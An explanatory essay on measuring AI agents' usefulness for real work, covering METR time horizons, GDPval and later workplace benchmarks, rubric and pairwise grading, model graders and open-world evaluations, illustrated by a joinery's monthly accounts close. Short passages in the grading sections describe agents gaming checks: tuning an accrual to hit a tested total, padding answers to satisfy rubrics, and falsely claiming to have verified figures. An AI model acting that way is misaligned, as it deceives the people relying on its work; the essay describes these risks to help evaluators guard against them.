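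### The November 2026 update

METR introduced a new task suite, TH2, in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models remain weaker. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

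Timing people on tasks this long is very expensive. If four people each spend 40 hours on a task, a suite of 50 tasks takes 8,000 hours of skilled work, or about four years for one full-time employee. Some attempts will also fail and yield no completion time.

The alternative is to estimate the lengths. If estimates for week-long tasks are as rough as those Barry examined, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take from 10 to 160 hours. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate long projects would not. It would lengthen the horizons of the strongest models most.

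*BRIDGE* (2026) describes a way to estimate how long tasks take people without timing more of them. The method estimates each task's difficulty from how well models do on it, then converts that difficulty into human time using tasks with known times. This costs less than timing people, but it assumes that tasks that are harder for models also take people longer, so an evaluator can't use the converted times to test that assumption.

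### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

METR supports the assumption partly with results from its original tasks, where the time people took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. Its explanation is that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill that any single step required.

The time a task takes people can still be a poor guide to how difficult it is for an agent. A bookkeeper might need all day to match 3,000 payments by hand, while an agent might need a few minutes. A bookkeeper who knows the firm's rule might take ten seconds to decide whether a £600 saw is equipment or an expense, while an agent might get it wrong. METR's requirement that a long task be a single piece of work excludes some jobs like matching payments, but it doesn't address quick tasks that agents find hard.

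Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the relation between human time and task difficulty on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let this amount vary, and estimated each task's difficulty from both its human time and which models solved it.

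The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold rise.

Their method predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did on all twelve measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 period. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models, so the finding changes the earlier part of the chart more than the recent part.

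Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its figures in minutes are wrong. It is more reliable for judging whether models are improving steadily than for deciding which tasks to hand over to them.

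A model's attempts at the same task were also strongly correlated in the data. They all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas METR's approach would predict about 60% if attempts were independent.

Outside software, the relation between human time and difficulty is often weaker. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found a low correlation on video-understanding tasks, and that a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of work. The nearly straight line also may not continue beyond the 30-hour limit of METR's old suite. Anyone who wants a time horizon for accounting should first plot agents' success against human time on accounting tasks. If success does not clearly fall as human time rises, the horizon is not worth calculating.

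### Higher reliability and the choice of trend

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that 50% success is a low bar and doesn't measure reliable performance. Barry's figures imply that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, compared with 12 hours at 50%. Marcus adds that METR would have plenty of room left on its old tasks if it required 80% or 95% success. The tasks are long enough for that, but the 80% horizon depends even more on the choice of curve than the 50% horizon does. Reasonable alternative curves raised it by up to 100% for recent models.

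METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. For the agent with an 8-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 2.4 minutes. At that level, the result would be meaningless if one task in fifty were broken. METR also points out that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher success levels.

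The practical difficulties are real, but the expectation that the 99% horizon will grow similarly is a guess. The formula implies that an agent's failure rate approaches zero as tasks get shorter, whereas real models occasionally fail trivial tasks. An agent that fails 2% of even the shortest tasks has no 99% horizon. The joinery owner needs nearly every close to be right, so testing the agent on many closes of the usual length would be more useful than extrapolating from its 50% horizon.

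The estimated growth rate depends on the period and the tasks. METR's first suite gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the first suite and 131 days with TH1.1. For models released since 2024, it was 109 and 89 days, respectively. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within that range, so it isn't evidence of a new acceleration. The choice of rate still matters for forecasts, because horizons grow tenfold in a year if they double every 3.6 months, but only a little more than threefold if they double every seven months.

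METR argues for an exponential trend because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date). It rejects an S-shaped trend, which would level off, because there has been no sign of slowing. Early data also can't show where an S-shaped curve would level off, because the first part of the curve looks exponential and small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

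These are good reasons not to forecast a particular ceiling, but there may still be one. The shorter doubling times since 2023 also suggest that no single exponential fits the whole period well.

An exponential rise in hours doesn't have to mean an exponential rise in ability, since Lewis's doubts about measuring the size of benchmark gains apply here too. In METR's formula, with a slope of 0.6, each doubling of an agent's horizon multiplies its odds of success on any given task by about 1.8. On the log-odds scale that statisticians usually use for ability on a test, an exponential rise in the horizon is therefore a straight line.

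## Building tests from real work

METR chose tasks to cover a wide range of lengths, so an employer can't use an agent's time horizon to work out how much of a particular job the agent can do. To find that out, an evaluator needs tasks from the job itself. Several organisations built such tests in 2025 and 2026, and the best scores ranged from under 3% to about 85%. The tests were realistic in different ways, which accounts for some of the spread.

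### Five properties of a realistic test

For the joinery firm's monthly close, realism would involve:

- **A known population of work.** The evaluator can say which closes the test represents, such as all of last year's closes at small building firms, and how the tasks were picked.
- **Context to find.** An email that nobody has pointed out shows that a £2,000 payment is a deposit on a kitchen.
- **Unclear instructions.** The owner says "close March" and doesn't mention accruals.
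- **Other people.** The timber merchant will send a missing bill, but only if someone asks for it.
- **Consequences.** If the agent gets a payment wrong, a supplier goes unpaid.

A test can have any of these without the others. An evaluator could draw closes at random from a thousand firms but spell out every step, so the test would have a known population but the agent would have no context to find. Another evaluator could invent a single firm and scatter its records over 2,000 files. The agent would then have plenty of context to find, but nobody could say which real firms the result applied to.

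Unclear instructions are a separate difficulty from missing information. In a case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client asked whether selling her flat in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't warn her that she would lose the break if the sale was delayed past August 2027. She hadn't asked about a deadline, but a good adviser would have mentioned it. A grader that checked only the answer to her question would have passed the agent.

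### How OpenAI built GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe OpenAI's attempt to cover a large part of the economy's office work. They built the test in five steps:

1. They chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. Within each sector, they picked the digital occupations with the highest total pay. A language model labelled each task in a US government database of occupations as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.
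3. They recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in these occupations, and 14 on average.
4. The professionals wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task had a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet.
5. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, and the writers revised it.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and used these for its main results. The median published task takes five hours, by the experts' own estimates.

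These steps give GDPval a well-defined population of occupations, but its tasks aren't a random sample of the work in those occupations. GDPval leaves out work that requires a company's own software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication with other people, such as an accountant's phone call to a client. Every occupation also counts equally in the published set, however many people it employs. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half the work in these occupations.

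The instructions are also much more detailed than those most workers get. *GDPVAL* (2025), a blog post about the benchmark, reproduces an audit task in which the model must calculate the change between two quarters, put it in column J and mark the sampled rows in column K. The instructions list the selection criteria, such as changes of more than 20% and five named entities with past problems. A manager might just ask an auditor to pick a sample, and choosing the criteria would be a large part of the auditor's job.

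OpenAI measured the effect of this help by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions left out hints about where to find data, how to approach the task and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

### What a GDPval score means

Graders from the relevant occupation see the request and the files, then rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. One comparison takes over an hour on average. In the main experiment, each model did every published task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human expert's work. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models in this first experiment, at 47.6%.

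The comparison was only partly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues note that Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, so graders may have recognised the models and favoured or penalised them.

Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time and with an automated grader 66% of the time. OpenAI doesn't consider the automated grader a full substitute. A win rate also counts all of a model's losses equally, however bad the work was. When OpenAI had other experts review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's work. About 29% called it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% for catastrophic errors such as recommending fraud. Most of the other ratings described work that was usable but weaker than the expert's.

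A win rate also says little about how much time a model saves. On average, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to check a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which made it 90 times faster than a person. If an expert checks its work and redoes whatever falls short, the average time is

model's time + checking time + (1 − w) × expert's time

where w is the win rate. With GPT-5's rate of 39%, this comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert works only 1.12 times faster than without the model. A win rate of 85% would raise this to 2.3 times, if nothing else changed. The formula treats every lost comparison as work the expert has to redo, which is too harsh, but it leaves out the cost of a serious error that the expert misses.

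Scores have risen quickly. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as 84.9%. Disagreement among graders may now be holding scores down. If graders disagreed only because of random mistakes, and there were no ties, an agreement rate of 71% would mean that each grader was wrong about 18% of the time. A model whose work was always better would then win only about 82% of comparisons. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, so graders probably agree more when one piece of work is clearly better, but their disagreement may still keep models from getting close to 100%.

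Artificial Analysis reruns the published tasks but compares models with each other rather than with people. It reports the results as Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the gap between two ratings to predict how often one side wins. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. On the usual scale, a ten-point gap means that the grader prefers the higher-rated model's work about 51% of the time. This kind of ranking can continue after models overtake the human experts, but it doesn't measure how their work compares with a professional's.

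### What later tests changed

**Paid projects.** *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including architectural designs, animations and games. The price and the original brief are good evidence that somebody wanted the work done. Human reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

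In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) put the top score at 4% in February 2026, compared with 74% on GDPval. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both tests rise. But they argue that even high scores wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

**Scattered files.** *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks, written by bankers, consultants and lawyers, in which agents have to search a simulated workspace for what they need. The best agent scored 24% in January. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a June test with 91 tasks set in four fictional company projects, each lasting several weeks. The projects contain nearly 2,000 files, plus more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other. The best model, Claude Fable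 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks.

AA-Briefcase also shows how much difficulty searching adds. Artificial Analysis counted how many files a model needed to read to meet each criterion. The stronger models passed about 55% of the criteria that required only the prompt, but about 40% of those that required five or more files. Criteria that draw on more files probably also take more reasoning, which may explain some of the drop.

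A model does each task in a separate run and doesn't see its own earlier work, so the projects are less continuous than they look. An error in week one can't affect the model's report in week four, whereas an agent that closes the joinery's books would have to deal in March with any mistakes it made in February.

In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis that gives AI agents long tasks in simulated workplaces. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12%. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the default time limit is eight hours per task, and the score is the average success rate over three attempts. In the finance example, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files.

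Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Each field counts equally, so Opus averaged nearly 15% across the other nine fields. Safety filters lowered some scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first.

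**Everyday tasks.** OpenAI's LifeVal, also from November, tests models on errands and household administration. OpenAI started from surveys of how people spend their time, then asked 3,995 people what they would want a personal assistant to do. About 100 ChatGPT users wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra's overall score as 80%, up from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

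The published examples make GPT-6 Astra look better than its 80% average. It scored 93.1% on finding a kindergarten after a move and 98% on organising volunteers before a flood, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026) lists three more examples, all with scores above 90%. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, OpenAI hasn't released the full set of tasks, the grading code or the margins of error, so outsiders can't check the average.

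### Why the scores were 3%, 12% and 80%

| Test | Source of the tasks | What counts towards the score | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Experts' experience of company projects | Meeting every criterion | 3% (June 2026) |
| GDPx | Hard tasks in eleven high-value fields | Passing the task, averaged over three attempts | 12% (November 2026) |
| LifeVal | Errands people want help with | Criteria written by users | 80% (November 2026) |

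The pass mark alone can account for a very large gap in scores. In another Surge AI test, GDP.pdf, models answer 100 questions about long professional documents. GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria on average, but it met all of them on only 25% of the questions. If a model had an independent 77% chance of meeting each criterion, it would have a 27% chance of meeting all the criteria on a five-criterion question. The stronger models on AA-Briefcase met roughly half of the criteria, so Fable 5's score would probably have been around 50% instead of 3% if Artificial Analysis had reported the average share of criteria met.

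LifeVal appears to give partial credit, since a score of 93.1% on a single task would otherwise probably require averaging many attempts. Partial credit suits work like a meal plan, which is still useful if it meets nine of ten requirements, better than work like a set of accounts, which may not be useful if one total is wrong.

GDPx's score is low partly by design. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable and left out government, property and insurance. They also discuss the expertise required to write tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. A low score on tasks selected for difficulty is partly a result of that selection, so it can't show what share of a field's work models can do. LifeVal's tasks came from what people said they wanted, which includes plenty of easier work. OpenAI also used LifeVal for a year to improve its models, so GPT-6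 Astra may do better on it than on errands OpenAI never tested.

The amount of context a model has to find also matters, but the 15-point drop on AA-Briefcase is small compared with the effect of the pass mark. Time limits probably explain even less. AA-Briefcase allows up to 500 turns per task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which used more turns than most models, averaged about 88. GDPx's eight-hour limit matters mainly because it allows longer assignments.

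The 3% also comes from an older model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, with a rating of 1811, ahead of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. These ratings combine the criteria with comparisons of analysis and presentation, so they don't show how many tasks the newer models complete perfectly.

Under30CEO cites the zeros in finance and law as a reason to keep people checking AI's work in accounting and tax. The advice is probably good, but the zeros are weak evidence for it. Analysing a private equity deal is very different from closing a small firm's books, and Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on Mercor's closing tasks. The article also suggests giving each vendor the same messy files a new employee would get, which is more useful advice for the joinery owner.

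### A realistic test for the joinery's agent

**Listing the work** comes first. Suppose an accounting practice with 60 small clients lets the evaluator use last year's records, which contain 720 monthly closes. The evaluator sorts them into three kinds and draws 40 at random, never using the same client twice. The evaluator deliberately takes a larger share of the rarer, harder kinds, because a purely random 40 would include only about four closes with an old error. The agent gets these results:

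| Kind of close | Share of the 720 | Tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 70% | 20 | 18 |
| Customer deposits or half-finished jobs | 20% | 10 | 7 |
| Error left over from an earlier month | 10% | 10 | 3 |

The agent passed 28 of 40 tasks, or 70%, but hard cases are more common in the test than in the practice's work. Weighting each kind of task by its share of the real work gives 0.7 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%, or 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. A test made only of old errors would have given the agent 30%. The joinery takes deposits most months, so its owner should pay more attention to the agent's 7 out of 10 on tasks of that kind than to the overall 80%.

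**Deciding what the agent must find** means listing every fact the agent needs to close the books correctly, and where it can get each one. The instruction might be only "close March", while the firm's rule for classifying equipment is in an old email and the timber merchant has the missing bill. If a fact isn't in the instruction or the records, and nobody has it, the task is impossible.

A language model can play the merchant. The evaluator should give it only the information the merchant would have, and tell it not to offer the bill until the agent asks. The evaluator can also run fresh copies of the agent on the same 40 closes with full instructions. If the copies pass 36 instead of 28, the agent's main weakness is working out what to do, and the owner could fix much of it by writing better instructions.

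Mistakes in a simulation have no real consequences, so the evaluator has to account for the harm they would cause in real work when scoring. For example, the evaluator should count paying a supplier twice as a serious error and report it separately from the pass rate, even if the rest of the accounting close is perfect.

**Piloting the tasks on bookkeepers** shows which ones are faulty. Two bookkeepers who had no part in writing the test attempt each close with the same files and instruction as the agent. Suppose the results are as follows:

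- On 25 closes, both match the answer key. These tasks can stay.
- On eight, the bookkeepers disagree with each other. If both answers are defensible, as with the £600 saw, the evaluator should either add the firm's rule to the records or accept both.
- On four, they agree with each other but not with the key, so the key may be wrong.
- On three, neither can finish. The evaluator has to find out whether the information is missing or just hard to find.

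A task that both bookkeepers failed is still fair if someone can show how to reach the answer from the records. If a task can't be fixed, the evaluator should replace it with another close of the same kind, because dropping it would change the mix of work. For the same reason, the evaluator shouldn't remove tasks just because current agents pass them. Removing them would make the test harder, but its score would no longer estimate how often the agent gets a close right.

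## Grading work that has no single right answer

The joinery's monthly close ends with a one-page note telling the owner how the month went. Software can check whether the ledger matches the bank statement, but two good bookkeepers would write different notes, and both could be right. An evaluator can grade such work by running automatic tests, applying a rubric, comparing two versions side by side, or asking an expert to judge the work as a whole.

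### Automatic tests

An automatic test is a program that checks finished work. For the March close, it might confirm that the ledger matches the bank statement, that the March entries are locked and that accruals total £4,150. It gives the same result each time it checks the same work, and it costs almost nothing to rerun. But it checks only what its writer thought of and could express in code, and no simple program can tell whether a note correctly explains a fall in profit.

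Tests can also reject good work, as some in SWE-bench Verified did. Those tests came with the original fixes. OpenAI explains in its audit of SWE-bench Pro that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, not to define a standard that any correct solution would meet.

An agent that can see or guess the checks can satisfy them without doing the work, for example by adjusting an accrual until the total comes to the required £4,150. Hiding the checks makes this harder.

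### Rubrics

With a rubric, the grader marks the work against a list of criteria, then either adds up the marks or requires the work to meet every criterion. Criteria for the owner's note might include giving the correct cash balance and naming the late timber bill as the reason profit fell. A rubric can cover qualities that code can't check, but it misses anything its writer left out. A note could meet every criterion and yet leave the one fact the owner needs until the last line.

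The usual way to game a rubric is to mention everything. A note that lists twenty possible reasons for the fall in profit will probably include the right one, so the rubric should also deduct marks for wrong reasons.

Requiring work to meet every criterion lowers scores sharply, as it did on AA-Briefcase, and longer lists lower them further. If an agent meets each of 20 independent criteria 95% of the time, it meets all of them only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). The grader's mistakes compound in the same way, so a grader that wrongly fails 1% of criteria will reject about 18% of notes that meet all 20.

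An all-or-nothing score is hard to interpret without knowing how many criteria each task has. In Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a set of 124 questions about how large programs work, the top models met every criterion on 30% of questions. Assuming the criteria are independent, these models would have met 79% of all criteria if each question had five, but 94% if each had twenty.

A compromise is to give partial credit in general but none to work that contains certain errors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, on which a piece of work gets a main score of zero if it contains a material factual error, such as an invented citation.

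### Side-by-side comparison

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two unlabelled pieces of work and picks the better one, as in GDPval. Nobody has to write an answer key, which helps when good work can take many forms. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), for example, people rate interactive 3D scenes built by different models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with a score of 1318, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1271. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means people would prefer Astra's scene over Fable's about 57% of the time.

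Comparing two pieces of work doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. If both notes give the wrong cash balance, one still wins. Evaluators can fix this by letting graders reject both, or by including a human-written note that the owner has already accepted.

Polish is the main reason a grader might prefer the weaker of two answers. A grader in a hurry may prefer a longer, better formatted note without checking its figures, and a developer who trains an agent on such preferences will get an agent that writes more polished notes.

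### Expert judgement of the whole

An expert can instead review the work as they would on an ordinary working day and decide whether to accept it. This can catch faults that nobody thought to list, but it is slow, and experts differ in how strict they are. An agent can also take advantage of an expert's limited time, for example by attaching a confident summary to forty pages of schedules that contain an error the expert may not reach.

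### Passing tests and being acceptable

METR has twice compared automatic tests with expert review. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the programmers' tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

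METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions, one per task, and found none ready to use. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had errors in its core functionality.

None of the 15 solutions was ready to use, but the true rate could still be as high as 18%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The rejected work also had some value. METR estimated that the four solutions that passed would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original programmers spent on an average task.

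The second study, from March 2026, used maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR didn't tell them which changes were AI-written.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 points lower than the models' scores on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

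The adjustment is rough. It treats the rejected human changes as noise, though some projects may have raised their standards. Because the 68% is based on 47 human changes, it also has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's published intervals leave out. That margin is too small to account for the gap. METR's two figures imply that the models averaged about 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers. Even if the human rate were 55%, the low end of that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points.

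Maintainers rejected some changes for style, but rejected others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The choice of grader also greatly affects time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both estimates are rough because the tasks vary little in length.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their changes after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults. Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is now more than a year old, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models. The study is still strong evidence that work can pass the tests without being acceptable.

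### Agreement between graders

One expert's judgment is an unreliable standard if maintainers reject a third of the changes their own projects once accepted. Evaluators usually have two graders mark the same work and report how often the graders agree, but this percentage can be misleading when most of the work is good.

Suppose two accountants each review the same 100 closes and reject 10, but never the same ones. Both accept the other 80, so they agree on 80%. Yet two graders who each rejected 10% at random would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

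kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so these accountants agree slightly less than chance. If their rejections had overlapped on five closes, they would have agreed on 90% of the closes and kappa would have been 0.44.

Low agreement between graders often means that the standard is unclear. The accountants should compare the closes they disagreed on, write a rule for each kind of dispute, and grade a new set. High agreement doesn't prove that the grades are accurate, because two graders who check only that the ledger balances will agree perfectly and both miss a false entry.

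### How FrontierCode 2.0 grades code

FrontierCode is meant to turn maintainers' judgement into grading that an evaluator can repeat. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, introduced the current version in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026). More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

The grading follows a method that Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe for the first version:

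- Ordinary tests check that the change works and breaks nothing else. On complex tasks, a language model can adapt the tests to a solution that uses, say, different function names.
- The agent's own tests run on the original, faulty code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there can't detect the fault.
- A scope check looks for changes that the task gave no reason to make.
- A language model reviews style and design against written instructions.

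Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would reject a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability.

In one task, the agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 kept sending the first line of long warnings through the new function and printing the remaining lines directly. The output is the same today, so an ordinary test would miss the problem, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would be separated from the rest. This is a real flaw, but giving the whole solution zero for it seems harsh, since a maintainer could ask for a quick fix.

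Task authors also test their own rubrics by submitting a deliberately incomplete solution to see whether it passes, and a valid but unusual one to see whether it fails. This would also work for the joinery's test, where an accountant could try to get a bad close past the grader.

Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code, the agent should fix both. The new version also separates models better. The eight models Cognition compares scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1, and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0.

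Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports the latest top score, 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The share of its changes that clear every blocker must be at least that high, because a change that clears them can still lose marks on lesser criteria. If such changes earn 85% of the marks on average, the share is about 58%.

It is harder to tell whether a maintainer would accept a change that clears the blockers. Each rubric reflects the standards of particular maintainers, and others might have different ones. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't examine the rubrics. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the previous version "Not enough info". The best check would be for maintainers who didn't write the rubrics to review a sample of solutions without seeing the scores.

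### Models as graders

Language models now do much of the grading that experts would otherwise do, and they have known biases. A model may favour the answer it reads first, the longer answer, or work by its own model family. An evaluator can test for order effects by showing the model each pair of answers in both orders, and count the result as a tie if the verdict changes. Padding an answer with empty sentences shows whether length alone raises its mark. Using a grader from a different developer gives some protection against favouritism towards its own model family.

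Human graders can have similar biases. METR checked whether its maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they saw the same problem again, and found no sign of either.

An agent can also write to impress the grader. It can easily add "I have checked every figure against the bank" whether or not it did, and a model that reads the note without opening the ledger may accept the claim. The grader should therefore have the records as well as the note.

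Checking a model grader is harder when experts disagree with each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark uses only the labels they reported being strongly confident in. On the resulting 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert.

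With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 points, so Fable 5 barely did better than chance. The gap between it and the experts is probably real. But the 77% is likely to overstate how often researchers agree about proposals in general, because discussion brings opinions together and the confidence filter removes close calls.

A larger test would have a smaller margin of error. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from conference papers, with reviewers' soundness scores as labels, which reduces the margin to about 3 points. However, the reviewers had read the finished papers, so their scores may partly reflect how well the researchers carried out their ideas.

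Developers could train models to score higher on such tests. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators says it is unclear whether gains on one benchmark of hard-to-check research judgement would carry over to others.

### When a model grader is good enough

Suppose an accountant and a model grade the same 200 closes. The accountant looks again at every disagreement and ends up with 160 good closes and 40 bad ones. The model wrongly rejects 8 of the good closes (5%) and wrongly accepts 10 of the bad ones (25%). It agrees with the accountant on 91%, which sounds good enough. But if an agent's true pass rate is p, the model will report

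0.95p + 0.25(1 − p)

An agent that gets 80% of closes right will score 81%, and one that gets 50% right will score 60%. The model's leniency shrinks a 30-point difference to 21 points. The evaluator can reverse the formula to recover the true rates if the model errs at the same rates with both agents.

A grading model can rank agents in the wrong order if it accepts bad work from some agents more often than from others. Suppose the model accepts 95% of correct closes from every agent, but one agent writes such convincing notes that the model also accepts half of its bad closes. If this agent gets 60% of closes right, it will score 77%. An agent that gets 70% right will score 74% if the model accepts 25% of its bad closes.

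A model grader is therefore good enough for a decision when its errors are too small to change that decision and it is about equally lenient with every agent in the comparison. Agreeing with experts as often as they agree with each other is a useful minimum but not sufficient, because differences among several experts partly cancel out over many closes, while one model's bias shifts the grades for all the closes in the same direction.

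Measuring a grader's leniency requires many examples of bad work. With 40 bad closes, the 25% error rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The evaluator can create more bad closes by planting known errors in good ones, as long as those errors resemble the ones agents make.

How much grading error is acceptable also depends on how the grades will be used. A grader that accepts a quarter of bad closes may be tolerable for a first screening of ten vendors, but not as the last check before suppliers get paid. The evaluator should repeat the comparison whenever the vendor updates its agent or the grader's model changes. Each time, the accountant should review a random sample that includes closes the grader accepted, because reviewing only rejected closes would miss the bad ones it accepted.

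## Single long tasks in the open world

Some jobs take too long or cost too much for an evaluator to run hundreds of times. The evaluator can instead give an agent one such job in a real setting and study closely what it does. For example, if the joinery's books for last year are in disorder, the owner could ask the agent to reconstruct them, which would include writing to real suppliers for missing bills. The owner could then go through the agent's work with an accountant.

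Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call this an open-world evaluation and give five criteria for it:

- **A real setting.** The agent deals with live users, services or platforms instead of a simulation.
- **Long duration.** The task would take a person days or weeks, in many steps that depend on one another.
- **Few tasks.** There are one or a handful, so researchers can examine each one closely.
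- **Human help.** People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- **Assessment by reading logs.** The evaluators rely mainly on the record of what the agent did, not on an average score.

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five. Closing the books for a single month at the joinery would be a borderline case, because it takes a bookkeeper only a few hours. GDPval's long tasks and expert graders bring it close to an open-world evaluation, but the version that Artificial Analysis grades automatically is closer to an ordinary benchmark.

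### Why benchmarks can mislead in both directions

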